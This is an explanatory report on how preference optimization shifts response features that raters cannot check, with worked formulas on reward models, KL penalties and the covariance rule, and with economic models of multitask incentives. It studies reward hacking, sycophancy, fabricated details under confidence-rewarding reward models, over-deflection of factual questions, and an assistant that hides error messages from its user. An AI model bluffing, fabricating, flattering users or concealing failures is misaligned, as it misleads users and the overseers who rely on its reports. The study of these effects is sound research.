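# Preference optimization and the response dimensions raters cannot check

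## What does it mean that a rater cannot check part of a response?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that aims to make a model produce responses that people prefer, or that other models prefer on their behalf. After pretraining, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then runs on into stray web-page text. Developers first train such a model on many examples of questions with good answers. Then they collect judgements about which of several answers is better, and train the model on those. The best-known method of training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

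A rater is whoever judges the responses, whether a paid annotator, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, or another AI model. AI raters are common. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that, among open preference datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture use judges of GPT-4's class, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use humans. Every rater has limited time and knowledge, and can verify only some properties of a response. This report examines the hypothesis that training mostly changes the properties whose worth the rater cannot verify.

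### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user writes: "I take lisinopril for blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back? Answer in three bullet points." The model drafts two responses. Response A is short and hedged: an occasional dose is usually fine for someone with healthy kidneys, regular use can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys, and a pharmacist should confirm. Response B is twice as long, with a flat yes, an explanation that the two drugs do not affect each other, and advice on stretching. The explanation is false because ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and B does not mention kidneys.

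When a rater reads responses A and B and picks B, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, B labeled "chosen", and A labeled "rejected". The row usually doesn't include the rater's reasons. Lambert warns that the chosen answer is often not correct, only preferred to the alternative.

Developers collect many thousands of such rows and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

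P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that B wins depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores mean even odds, while B wins 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher and 95% of the time if it is 3 higher. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If raters keep choosing long and confident answers, the scores for such answers go up, whatever the raters' reasons.

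The last step changes the language model itself. In this setting the model is the policy, written π: for each prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability. The model as it stood before preference optimization is the base policy, π_base. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the base policy would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the charge for that movement. With an unrestricted choice of π, the problem has an exact solution:

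π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. So training reweights what the base policy already does. Say the base policy writes A and B equally often and B scores one point higher. At β = 1 the trained policy writes B about 2.7 times as often as A. At β = 0.25 the ratio is about 55. A larger β therefore means less movement. (Readers who go to the literature should watch for the opposite convention: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the inverse quantity.)

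Two other methods have much the same effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Solving the equation above for r gives β · log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) plus a term that is identical for both responses and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the pairs, widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in how much their log probabilities have changed from the base model. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N responses, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. All of these methods get information about quality only from raters' choices, and none includes a step that checks whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril.

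### When the score and the quality come apart

The score is a stand-in for quality, so optimizing it is risky. This risk is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) recounts Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. The causal variant fits the ibuprofen case best. Thorough answers tend to be long, but adding sentences on stretching does not make an answer thorough.

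Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without raising the quality it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where quality gets worse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small open models against reward models they had made, and used two stronger reward models to measure true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in measured quality, but measured quality levelled off and hardly fell. The narrower definition would exclude most of this, which seems wrong when about half the gain in score came without better quality. The quality measure is itself a pair of reward models, though two AI judges from an unrelated model family agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

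### Seeing a feature and knowing its worth

A response dimension is any property that can differ between responses to the same prompt, such as length, tone or correctness. A dimension is checkable if the rater can tell, with the time and material given, whether a change in it makes the response better.

Under this definition, a rater can see a feature of a response and still be unable to check it, because checking means judging the feature's worth. The rater of the ibuprofen answers can easily see that response B is longer than A and sounds more confident, but cannot tell whether the extra sentences are true or needed, or whether the confidence is justified.

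Raters who cannot check part of a response rely on cues, which are visible features they take as signs of quality. For example, they may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable, because people with a reputation to lose often do know the subject when they sound sure, and a rater with a minute per pair has little else to go on. But the dataset records a choice based on a cue in the same way as a choice based on checking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from preferences that raters construct on the spot from whatever stands out, and from "non-attitudes", which are choices with no view behind them. A reward model trained only on choices treats all three as the same kind of evidence.

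### The same answer before two raters

Whether a rater can check part of a response depends on the rater's knowledge, time and reference materials as well as on the text. A layman with one minute to read response B can confirm that it has three bullet points and answers the question. A pharmacist with a drug-interaction reference open can easily see that its explanation is false and that it lacks a kidney warning. The same pharmacist would lose some of that advantage with forty pairs to get through before lunch and no reference at hand.

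Medical studies show the gap between expert and lay raters fairly directly. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians grade 150 AI answers to real patients' questions, then showed laypeople a selection alongside doctors' answers. The laypeople rated the AI answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy about as highly as the doctors' own. Length is unlikely to have helped them tell the answers apart, since the doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers averaged between 40 and 47 words, with no significant difference.

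*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares physicians with ChatGPT on questions about medicines. Beginner, advanced and expert evaluators judged the same 70 pairs of answers. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943 (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), but alpha was only 0.486 for which answers contained factual errors. The expert found errors in 39 of the 70 chatbot answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. Their choices would still have been nearly interchangeable as preference data, so agreement among raters is poor evidence that they have checked the facts. However, the less expert evaluators nearly always preferred the same answer as the expert, which suggests that a rater who misses errors can still choose well.

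Laypeople can also detect some inaccuracies. In *But it sounded confident*, 79% of participants accepted one accurate piece of chatbot advice about chest pain as accurate, and 27% accepted an inaccurate piece on the same complaint. Whether a rater can check something is a matter of degree, and the definition draws a sharp line for convenience.

### Three groups of dimensions

For a given rater, the dimensions fall into three groups. The table sorts them for a layman with a minute to spare.

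| Group | Typical dimensions | In the ibuprofen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and checkable | a requested format, a word limit, the language of the reply | are there three bullet points? |
| Visible, with unverifiable worth | length, displayed confidence, framing, choice of emphasis | is the flat "yes" justified, and does the stretching advice belong there? |
| Invisible | omissions, obscure errors, later consequences | the missing kidney warning, and the user's blood pressure a month later |

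Lambert gives a clear example of a checkable dimension. A prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and anyone who can read can check whether the poem does this. Developers can build the training pair without a rater by generating one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without it. A rater can't judge whether the poem is good by checking the first letter of each sentence.

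A dimension is invisible when the rater does not notice that two responses differ on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. The user compares a log that contains an error with one that doesn't, and prefers the clean log even though the installation failed both times, because the user judges only the logs and not the true state of the machine. Displayed confidence is different because the rater sees it but has to guess whether to reward or punish it. An error that is invisible to one rater may also be checkable by another, such as a pharmacist reading a claim about a drug.

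Unrequested formatting is hard to classify. A reader can often tell whether bullet points make a text easier to use, so the value of formatting is partly checkable. But a tidy layout may also suggest that the content is sound, and to that extent formatting belongs with length and confidence. Any comparison of which group changes more depends on how such borderline features are classified.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw a related but different set of distinctions. They ask how much of people's preferences a computer program can predict, how much more a written rubric adds, and how much only a model trained directly on the choices picks up. Length is verifiable in their scheme because a program can measure it, but uncheckable in the sense used here because counting words does not settle whether the words were worth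 having. Conversely, a mathematician may reliably recognise an elegant proof without being able to write a rubric for elegance. Their results also add a caution to the table above. Even in mathematics, programs and rubrics together fell 8 to 26 percent short of the full model, so a subject where correctness is checkable still leaves room for other kinds of preference.

### Three predictions

Loosely stated, the hypothesis is hard to lose with. If hedging rises, raters rewarded caution; if it falls, they rewarded confidence. It becomes testable once it commits to something:

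1. Visible dimensions with unverifiable worth move more during preference optimization than checkable ones do.
2. Cues grow without the quality that raters take them to signal.
3. The effect shrinks when raters get the means to check, such as sources, tools or more time.

The comparison with checkable dimensions needs a common scale, because a rise of 200 words cannot be compared directly with a rise of five points in format compliance. One option is to divide each change by the spread among the base policy's responses. The comparison also needs dimensions that can still improve. A model that already follows 98% of format requests cannot improve much, so a lack of change would be little evidence about raters.

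Reward models that cannot check facts can push policies in opposite directions, depending on which cues they score higher, so the direction of movement has to come from a measurement made beforehand. Wang and colleagues trained policies with two reward models, neither of which could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident specifics and the other to displays of diligence. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained with the first reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained with the second did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

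Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion is evidence against a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which being uncheckable is enough to make a feature change. Neither reward model penalised this agreement, yet it did not grow, staying within nine percentage points of its starting level in every combination. To change, an uncheckable feature must also tend to accompany higher scores among the responses that the base policy already writes. An uncheckable feature that raters demonstrably favour but that does not change would count against the hypothesis, as would a checkable feature that changes just as much as uncheckable ones.

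Testing the prediction that cues grow requires measuring each cue separately from the quality raters infer from it. The prediction holds if answers become more confident while accuracy stays the same, or longer without containing more of what the user needs. It fails if confidence and accuracy rise together, because raters were then right to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

The prediction about giving raters the means to check is the most informative of the three because it can distinguish this explanation from a rival one. Lambert describes preference optimization as largely about style, and raters may want a warmer tone for its own sake. Style would then change more than format compliance even if raters could check everything, and the first prediction would come true for a reason unrelated to checking. Giving raters the source documents about the kidneys should weaken their preference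 for response B if they liked it because it seemed knowledgeable, but not if they simply enjoy long and confident answers.

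## What decides which features of a response move?

The trained policy has the formula π_base · e^(r/β) / Z, so how a feature moves depends on how it varies with the reward among the responses that the base policy already writes. Shapira and colleagues prove this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the proof covers any feature with a bounded score, including correctness, hedging, and length up to a limit. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

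### The covariance rule

Take one prompt, and let g(y) measure the feature, say 1 if response y sounds confident and 0 if it doesn't. Write w(y) = e^(r(y)/β) for the weight that training puts on y, so that Z is the base policy's average of w. After training, the average of g equals the base policy's average of g·w, divided by Z. Subtracting the average of g before training gives

change in g = (avg[g·w] − avg[g] · avg[w]) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z

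The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to carry more weight, and negative if they carry less. This holds exactly at every β. If reward differences are small compared with β, then w is close to 1 + r/β, and the change simplifies to

change in g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

(Shapira and colleagues multiply by their inverted β instead.) Dividing by the feature's standard deviation (SD) under the base policy puts all features on one scale:

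change in g, in standard deviations ≈ corr(g, r) · SD(r) / β

The factor SD(r)/β is the same for every feature, so under mild optimization the features that correlate most with the reward move most. Checkability can matter only through its effect on r, because it is not itself a term in these formulas.

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, let p be the share of base responses that have it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of responses with and without it. Then

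change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the responses have the feature, and zero when all or none do. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by m₁/m₀, and this form is easier to calculate with.

### One example, three raters

Suppose that half of the base policy's answers to a question are correct and half sound confident, independently of each other. The reward is the probability that the rater accepts the answer, plus 0.3 for a confident tone, which represents a simple preference for confident answers. β is 0.25.

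A perfect checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. A correct and confident answer then scores 1.3 and gets a weight of e^5.2, about 181. A correct but hedged answer gets e^4, about 55; a wrong and confident one gets e^1.2, about 3.3; and a wrong and hedged one gets 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 240, gives each kind of answer's share under the trained policy.

A weak checker accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever their tone. A third rater checks just as weakly but takes confidence as a sign of knowledge, so accepts confident answers 20 percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong.

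| Answers | Base policy | Perfect checker | Weak checker | Weak checker who trusts confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 25% | 75.5% | 53.0% | 60.8% |
| Correct, hedged | 25% | 22.7% | 16.0% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, confident | 25% | 1.4% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| Wrong, hedged | 25% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| **All correct** | 50% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| **All confident** | 50% | 77% | 77% | 88% |

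The reward for being correct is 1 with the perfect checker and 0.2 with the weak one. With the weak checker, the odds of a correct answer therefore rise by a factor of e^0.8, or 2.2, instead of 55. The odds of a confident tone rise by a factor of 3.3 with either checker, because the bonus for tone is the same. For the weak checker, the simplified formula predicts gains of 20 points in correctness and 30 in confident tone, close to the actual 19 and 27. For the perfect checker, it predicts that correctness rises by 100 points from 50%, which is impossible, so the exact formula is necessary when rewards are strong.

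Weak checking alone therefore raises the cue's share of the movement without making the cue itself move more. The model ends up equally confident with either checker, but confidence accounts for 36% of the combined movement (27 of 75 points) with the perfect checker and 59% (27 of 46) with the weak one. The prediction that features raters can see but whose worth they can't verify will move more than features they can check may thus come true merely because correctness moved less.

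### How the cue itself can grow

Training makes a confident tone even more common if the tone influences what the rater believes. With the third rater, a confident tone is worth 0.5 in total, and its odds rise by a factor of 7.4. After training, 88% of answers sound confident, and confident errors make up 27% of all answers, slightly more than before.

The cue also becomes more common if training holds the policy's total movement fixed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. In the example, the perfect checker's policy ends at a KL divergence of 0.76 from the base policy, and the weak checker's at 0.23. To move the weak checker's policy as far as the perfect checker's, a developer would have to lower β to about 0.11. Correctness would then reach 86%, and confidence would rise from 77% to 94% even though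 the rater's preference for confidence had not changed.

Some algorithms have a similar effect without any target. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is 0.18 with the weak checker and 0.52 with the perfect checker, so the same 0.3 bonus for tone counts for nearly three times as much with the weak checker early in training.

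All this assumes a rater who is unsure about facts but consistent about tone. But raters can also be careless about everything, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates in the Bradley-Terry model by dividing every reward difference by a noise factor. Doubling the noise factor halves every difference, so a rater who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. The rewards for tone and correctness would shrink together, and tone's share would stay roughly the same.

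### Strong optimization can reverse the direction

Because the weight e^(r/β) grows exponentially with the reward, a few very high-scoring responses can outweigh many decent ones when β is small. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which this reverses the direction of the change. Suppose half of the base responses are confident and score 1. Of the hedged half, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Confident responses have the higher mean, 1 against 0.3, and mild optimization favours them, raising their share to 55% at β = 2. At β = 0.5 their share falls to 15%, because the few hedged responses that score 3 now carry most of the weight.

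Best-of-N selection follows its own version of the covariance rule. Let U(y) be the share of base responses that score no higher than y. Then, leaving ties aside,

change in g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking of answers matters here, and a larger N puts more weight on the very top of it. In the construction above, the share of confident answers rises to 77% at N = 4, then falls to 44% at N = 16 and 4% at N = 64. So a feature's average reward can wrongly predict whether the feature becomes more or less common, and a trial with light optimization may not reveal the error. The reversal looks benign in this case, but the rare high-scoring answers could just as well be flattering ones that the reward model overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not fix heavy-tailed reward errors like these.

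*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-N with exponential reweighting of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and measured quality improved along a curve of the same shape. Both methods only select from responses the base policy wrote, whereas reinforcement learning can go beyond them. In the rent-seeking experiments by Wang and colleagues, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned gain in score after 600 steps of training in one setting, but for none of it under best-of-N selection.

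### From raters' choices to the reward

A reward model learns r from raters' choices, so a bias in those choices affects optimization through r. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues study mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They compute the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in each pair, and average these to get a bias score B. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. When B is positive, mild optimization increases agreement.

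A dataset in which sycophantic answers usually win can still train against sycophancy, because B is an average of log-odds rather than a count of wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, yet B is about −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement lower on average.

Real choices rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof still guarantees a reward gap of at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on the choice probabilities for mixed pairs, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The guarantee is rather loose. With δ = 0.1, an average error of three percentage points is enough to cancel a bias of 0.33 in this bound.

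B could be positive because raters find agreement supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Given the second possibility, the authors conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. They also derive a remedy. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so subtracting β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response exactly cancels any increase. The paper reports no experiments on either idea, and the remedy requires a reliable detector of agreement.

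The experiments test whether reward models favour agreement and whether optimization then follows that preference. Three public reward models, of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored 64 generated responses that agreed with a user's mistaken hint or challenge and 64 that corrected it, for each question. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on about 30 to 40% of prompts, so the models favoured correction on most. Agreement scored higher slightly more often with "are you sure?" challenges than with suggested answers, and the three models differed little.

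The next experiment split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N selection to a separate policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The policy was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

There is reason for some caution about the 30 to 40% figure. The two sets of responses came from different system prompts, one telling the model to support the user and the other to put accuracy first. The authors acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging style as well as to agreement, and they did not control for length. Also, not every prompt contains a misconception. One of their examples asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

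### Does real training follow the rule?

The formulas describe a policy that has reached its optimum, but training runs usually stop well short of that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They retrained copies of a reward model to reward or penalize headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They computed each feature's covariance with the change in reward on samples from the current policy, and used the results to fix their forecasts before training. They then ran 54 training runs on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters.

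In the main analysis, the covariance forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent sign, and it explained 82% of the movement in headers, list markers and length. Another forecast, based on how much the score drops when someone deletes a feature, explained 50%. Nearly all of the difference was in length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% and the other explained 7%. Longer responses tend to have more headers, so a reward for headers also lengthened responses. When the researchers swapped in reward models trained on more data, which is a more ordinary edit, the covariance forecast still explained 66%.

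The division by β held up less well than the rest of the rule. At the optimum, a unit of covariance should have moved a feature by 1/β = 200 units, but after 200 steps it had moved the feature by between 41 and 49. Early movement did not depend on β, and later movement grew more slowly than 1/β as β fell. In real training runs, then, the covariance is a good guide to which features move, but how far they move depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. The covariance also changes during training. A similar forecast of the gap between score and quality ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed.

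The rule also explains why agreement with a user's wrong suggestion did not grow in the rent-seeking experiments. Wang and colleagues found that answers adopting the suggestion scored within about 0.2 standard deviations of answers that did not, so agreement had almost no covariance with the reward. The stronger reward models, however, scored answers adopting the suggestion 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. The rule explains fabrication less well. One reward model scored invented details and honest uncertainty about equally in one policy's responses before training, yet fabrication fell steeply during training, probably because the policy was learning to deflect factual questions in general.

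Features can move this way even when the checking is perfect. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer attached, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test set. At 75% or 90%, two of three runs did. This pattern makes sense because following a suggestion beats guessing among four options only if the suggestion is right more than a quarter of the time. They tracked the change with the Price equation, an exact identity from evolutionary biology, using the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one in place of the reward. The equation matched the measured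 changes closely, but it requires the updated policy, so it can account for changes only after they happen.

The worked example excluded this effect by making tone and correctness independent. If instead 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones sound confident, and tone earns no bonus, training with the perfect checker raises the share of confident-sounding answers from 50% to 69%, while training with the weak checker raises it only to 58%. An increase in confidence after training is therefore not by itself evidence of weak checking.

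### Features that hardly vary

The covariance between a feature and the reward can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so a feature that barely varies in the base policy tends to move little. Suppose only 1% of base responses about ibuprofen include a kidney warning. At β = 0.25, a reward of 0.3 for the warning raises that to about 3%, while the same reward would raise a feature that starts at 50% to 77%. A large enough reward can in principle make a rare feature more frequent, but only if the feature sometimes occurs and training samples it. In the forecasting experiments, resource lists appeared in 3% of responses and moved only about a tenth as far per unit of covariance as headers or length did.

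The reward also needs to vary between responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow whenever a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if those scores rank every pair correctly. In their experiments, training on a less accurate reward model that spread its scores more widely could improve true quality faster than training on the true reward.

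If the base policy gets a question wrong every time, even a pharmacist with a reference book has no correct answer to reward. The lack of progress then looks the same as it would if raters couldn't check the answers.

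## What happens to quality that the rater does not see?

By the covariance rule, training does not change accuracy if correctness is uncorrelated with the reward. But long before language models existed, economists who study pay concluded that rewarding the work an employer can measure may reduce effort on the work the employer cannot measure.

### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The worker weighs the pay against the personal burden of the effort. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing to drill what the test covers.

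Their starkest result concerns a building contractor who can spend time on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure, or on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can. Suppose the contractor is happy to work 40 hours a week without a bonus and cares only about the total hours. On a fixed wage, the contractor will divide those hours however the homeowner wishes. But with even a tiny bonus for punctuality, the contractor can earn more without working longer by moving hours away from courtesy and detail, and so will move all of them. Because the model assumes that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, the homeowner does best by offering no bonus.

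This depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. In the general case, the best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured effort. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. The second term is the side effect of the bonus on unmeasured work. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero. When it is negative, as when preparing a lesson on basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning too, a bonus for the measured task increases both.

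### The same argument for AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. They begin with four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, N in all.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
3. The AI system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
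4. The system has a finite budget of effort to spread over the dimensions.

Quality in dimension i is g_i(e_i), which rises with the effort e_i but with diminishing returns. The developer wants to maximise the sum of w_i · g_i(e_i), where w_i is the true importance of each dimension. The trained system behaves as if it maximised the same sum with different weights:

measured dimensions: w̃_i = λ · r_i + (1 − λ) · w_i

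unmeasured dimensions: w̃_i = (1 − λ) · w_i

Here r_i is the weight the evaluation gives to dimension i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, drives behaviour. The distortion index, D_i = w̃_i / w_i, equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and is higher for every measured one.

Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and normally get less. The best allocation under any set of weights equalises the marginal return, w̃_i · g_i′(e_i), across dimensions. If an unmeasured dimension got more effort than in the ideal allocation, the other dimensions would also have to get more for their marginal returns to fall to the same level, because their index is at least as high. Every dimension would then exceed its ideal share, and the total would exceed the budget.

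For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 100. The ideal split is 50 and 50. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with its correct weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The split then becomes 80 and 20, and total value falls from 14.1 to 13.4.

The paper proposes the index D as a forecast, because developers can estimate r_i from a reward model's gradients before deployment. But its rule for reading D is wrong in one respect, because it predicts more effort than ideal on a measured dimension only when D is above 1. In the example, D is 1, yet effort rises from 50 to 80. When r is 0.8, D drops to 0.9 and effort still rises to 76, because the effort withdrawn from the unmeasured dimension goes to what is measured. A higher D also doesn't guarantee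 more effort in absolute terms unless the dimensions are equally important.

The second axiom is also weaker than it looks. A reward model's single output can depend on every dimension, though Wang and Huang argue that it measures only one. A score equal to the developer's true objective, for example, would produce the ideal allocation. The proof requires some dimensions to have no weight in the evaluation. Raters who accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones give correctness some weight, so the theory assumes a weight of zero where the actual weight is often only small.

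The same objection applies to their result about AI agents with many tools. They assume that each interacting pair of tools adds a dimension of quality, so 10 tools can add 45 dimensions and 20 tools can add 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero. But the share of dimensions covered can differ from the share of value covered, and a single test of whether the finished task works can depend on many of those pairs at once.

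### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

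Their example is a content recommender whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the system optimizes only the first two. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5. The total then falls towards 14.1 as diversity and well-being approach zero, if zero is their minimum. So a developer who stops early may see only improvement from an objective that would eventually do harm.

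The paper also gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Any change to the world must become infeasible or undesirable if pushed far enough, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The second condition is doubtful for a single chatbot answer because its accuracy can't fall below 0%, though acting on the answer may have much worse consequences.

### How a cue grows while quality loses out

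These models seem to contradict the hypothesis, but both can be true of the same response if a policy can produce a cue without the quality it is supposed to indicate. In the models, effort shifts away from dimensions that evaluators cannot measure, whereas the hypothesis is that training mostly changes features whose worth raters cannot verify. Length and a confident tone are measured in the economists' sense, because raters see and respond to them. The knowledge or thoroughness that these cues are supposed to indicate goes unmeasured.

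Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. Scores on that test were a reasonable measure of basic skills as long as teaching was the easiest way to raise the scores.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator can still encourage real effort rather than cheating. In one example, a student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both scores. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. The student gains more by cheating if the grade counts only the test, but more by studying if the grade is the sum of both scores, because an hour of studying then adds 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3.

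When each score has its own shortcut, we can test whether any such grade exists by dividing the yield of honest effort by the yield of the shortcut for each score, then adding the ratios. If the sum is at least 1, some weighting of the scores makes honest effort the best choice. Otherwise, no grading rule that rewards higher scores can do so. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3, so such a weighting exists.

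For a language model, the shortcuts often take very little effort. Suppose one unit of effort spent looking up the ibuprofen interaction adds one unit each of confident tone and technical detail, while the same effort adds five units of tone if spent bluffing or four of detail if spent inventing a mechanism. The model can then match the tone and detail of a looked-up answer with 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 units of effort, so no weighting of tone and detail makes looking it up worthwhile. If raters could also see whether a quoted source supports the claim, and faking that took as much effort as finding a real source, the shortcuts would take 1.45 units and a suitable weighting would make looking it up worthwhile. The theorem doesn't cover raters who mark an answer down for sounding too sure, because it assumes that more of a feature never lowers the score.

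Raising the standard does little if the costs of manipulation and improvement stay the same. In a related model of pass-or-fail decisions, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that moving the pass mark changes which people manipulate their features, but the overall pattern of manipulation and improvement depends only on the relative cost and effectiveness of the two.

### Does unseen quality actually fall?

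Wang and Huang compare the trained system with an ideal one, and their model contains no base policy. Training can therefore increase effort on a dimension and still leave it below the ideal. Suppose the system in the numerical example began by putting 10 units into each dimension and wasting the other 80 on stray web-page text. If training moves it to 80 units on the measured dimension and 20 on the unmeasured one, effort on the unmeasured dimension doubles but remains below the ideal of 50.

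The fixed budget matters more, but only some preference optimization set-ups have one. With β fixed, the weak checker in the earlier example produces 69% accuracy whether or not it also likes a confident tone. But if the developer holds the KL divergence at 0.23, movement toward a confident tone leaves less for correctness. If the checker had no preference for confidence, the same amount of movement would have brought accuracy to 82%. A length limit also creates a fixed budget. In an answer with three bullet points, the stretching advice may displace the kidney warning.

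Training can also improve visible and invisible quality together. More careful reasoning can make an answer more coherent, which raters notice, and more accurate, which they may not. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured dimensions can benefit this way but maintain that some under-investment remains. Their proof assumes that each dimension depends only on its own effort, so it doesn't establish this for cases where the same effort improves several dimensions.

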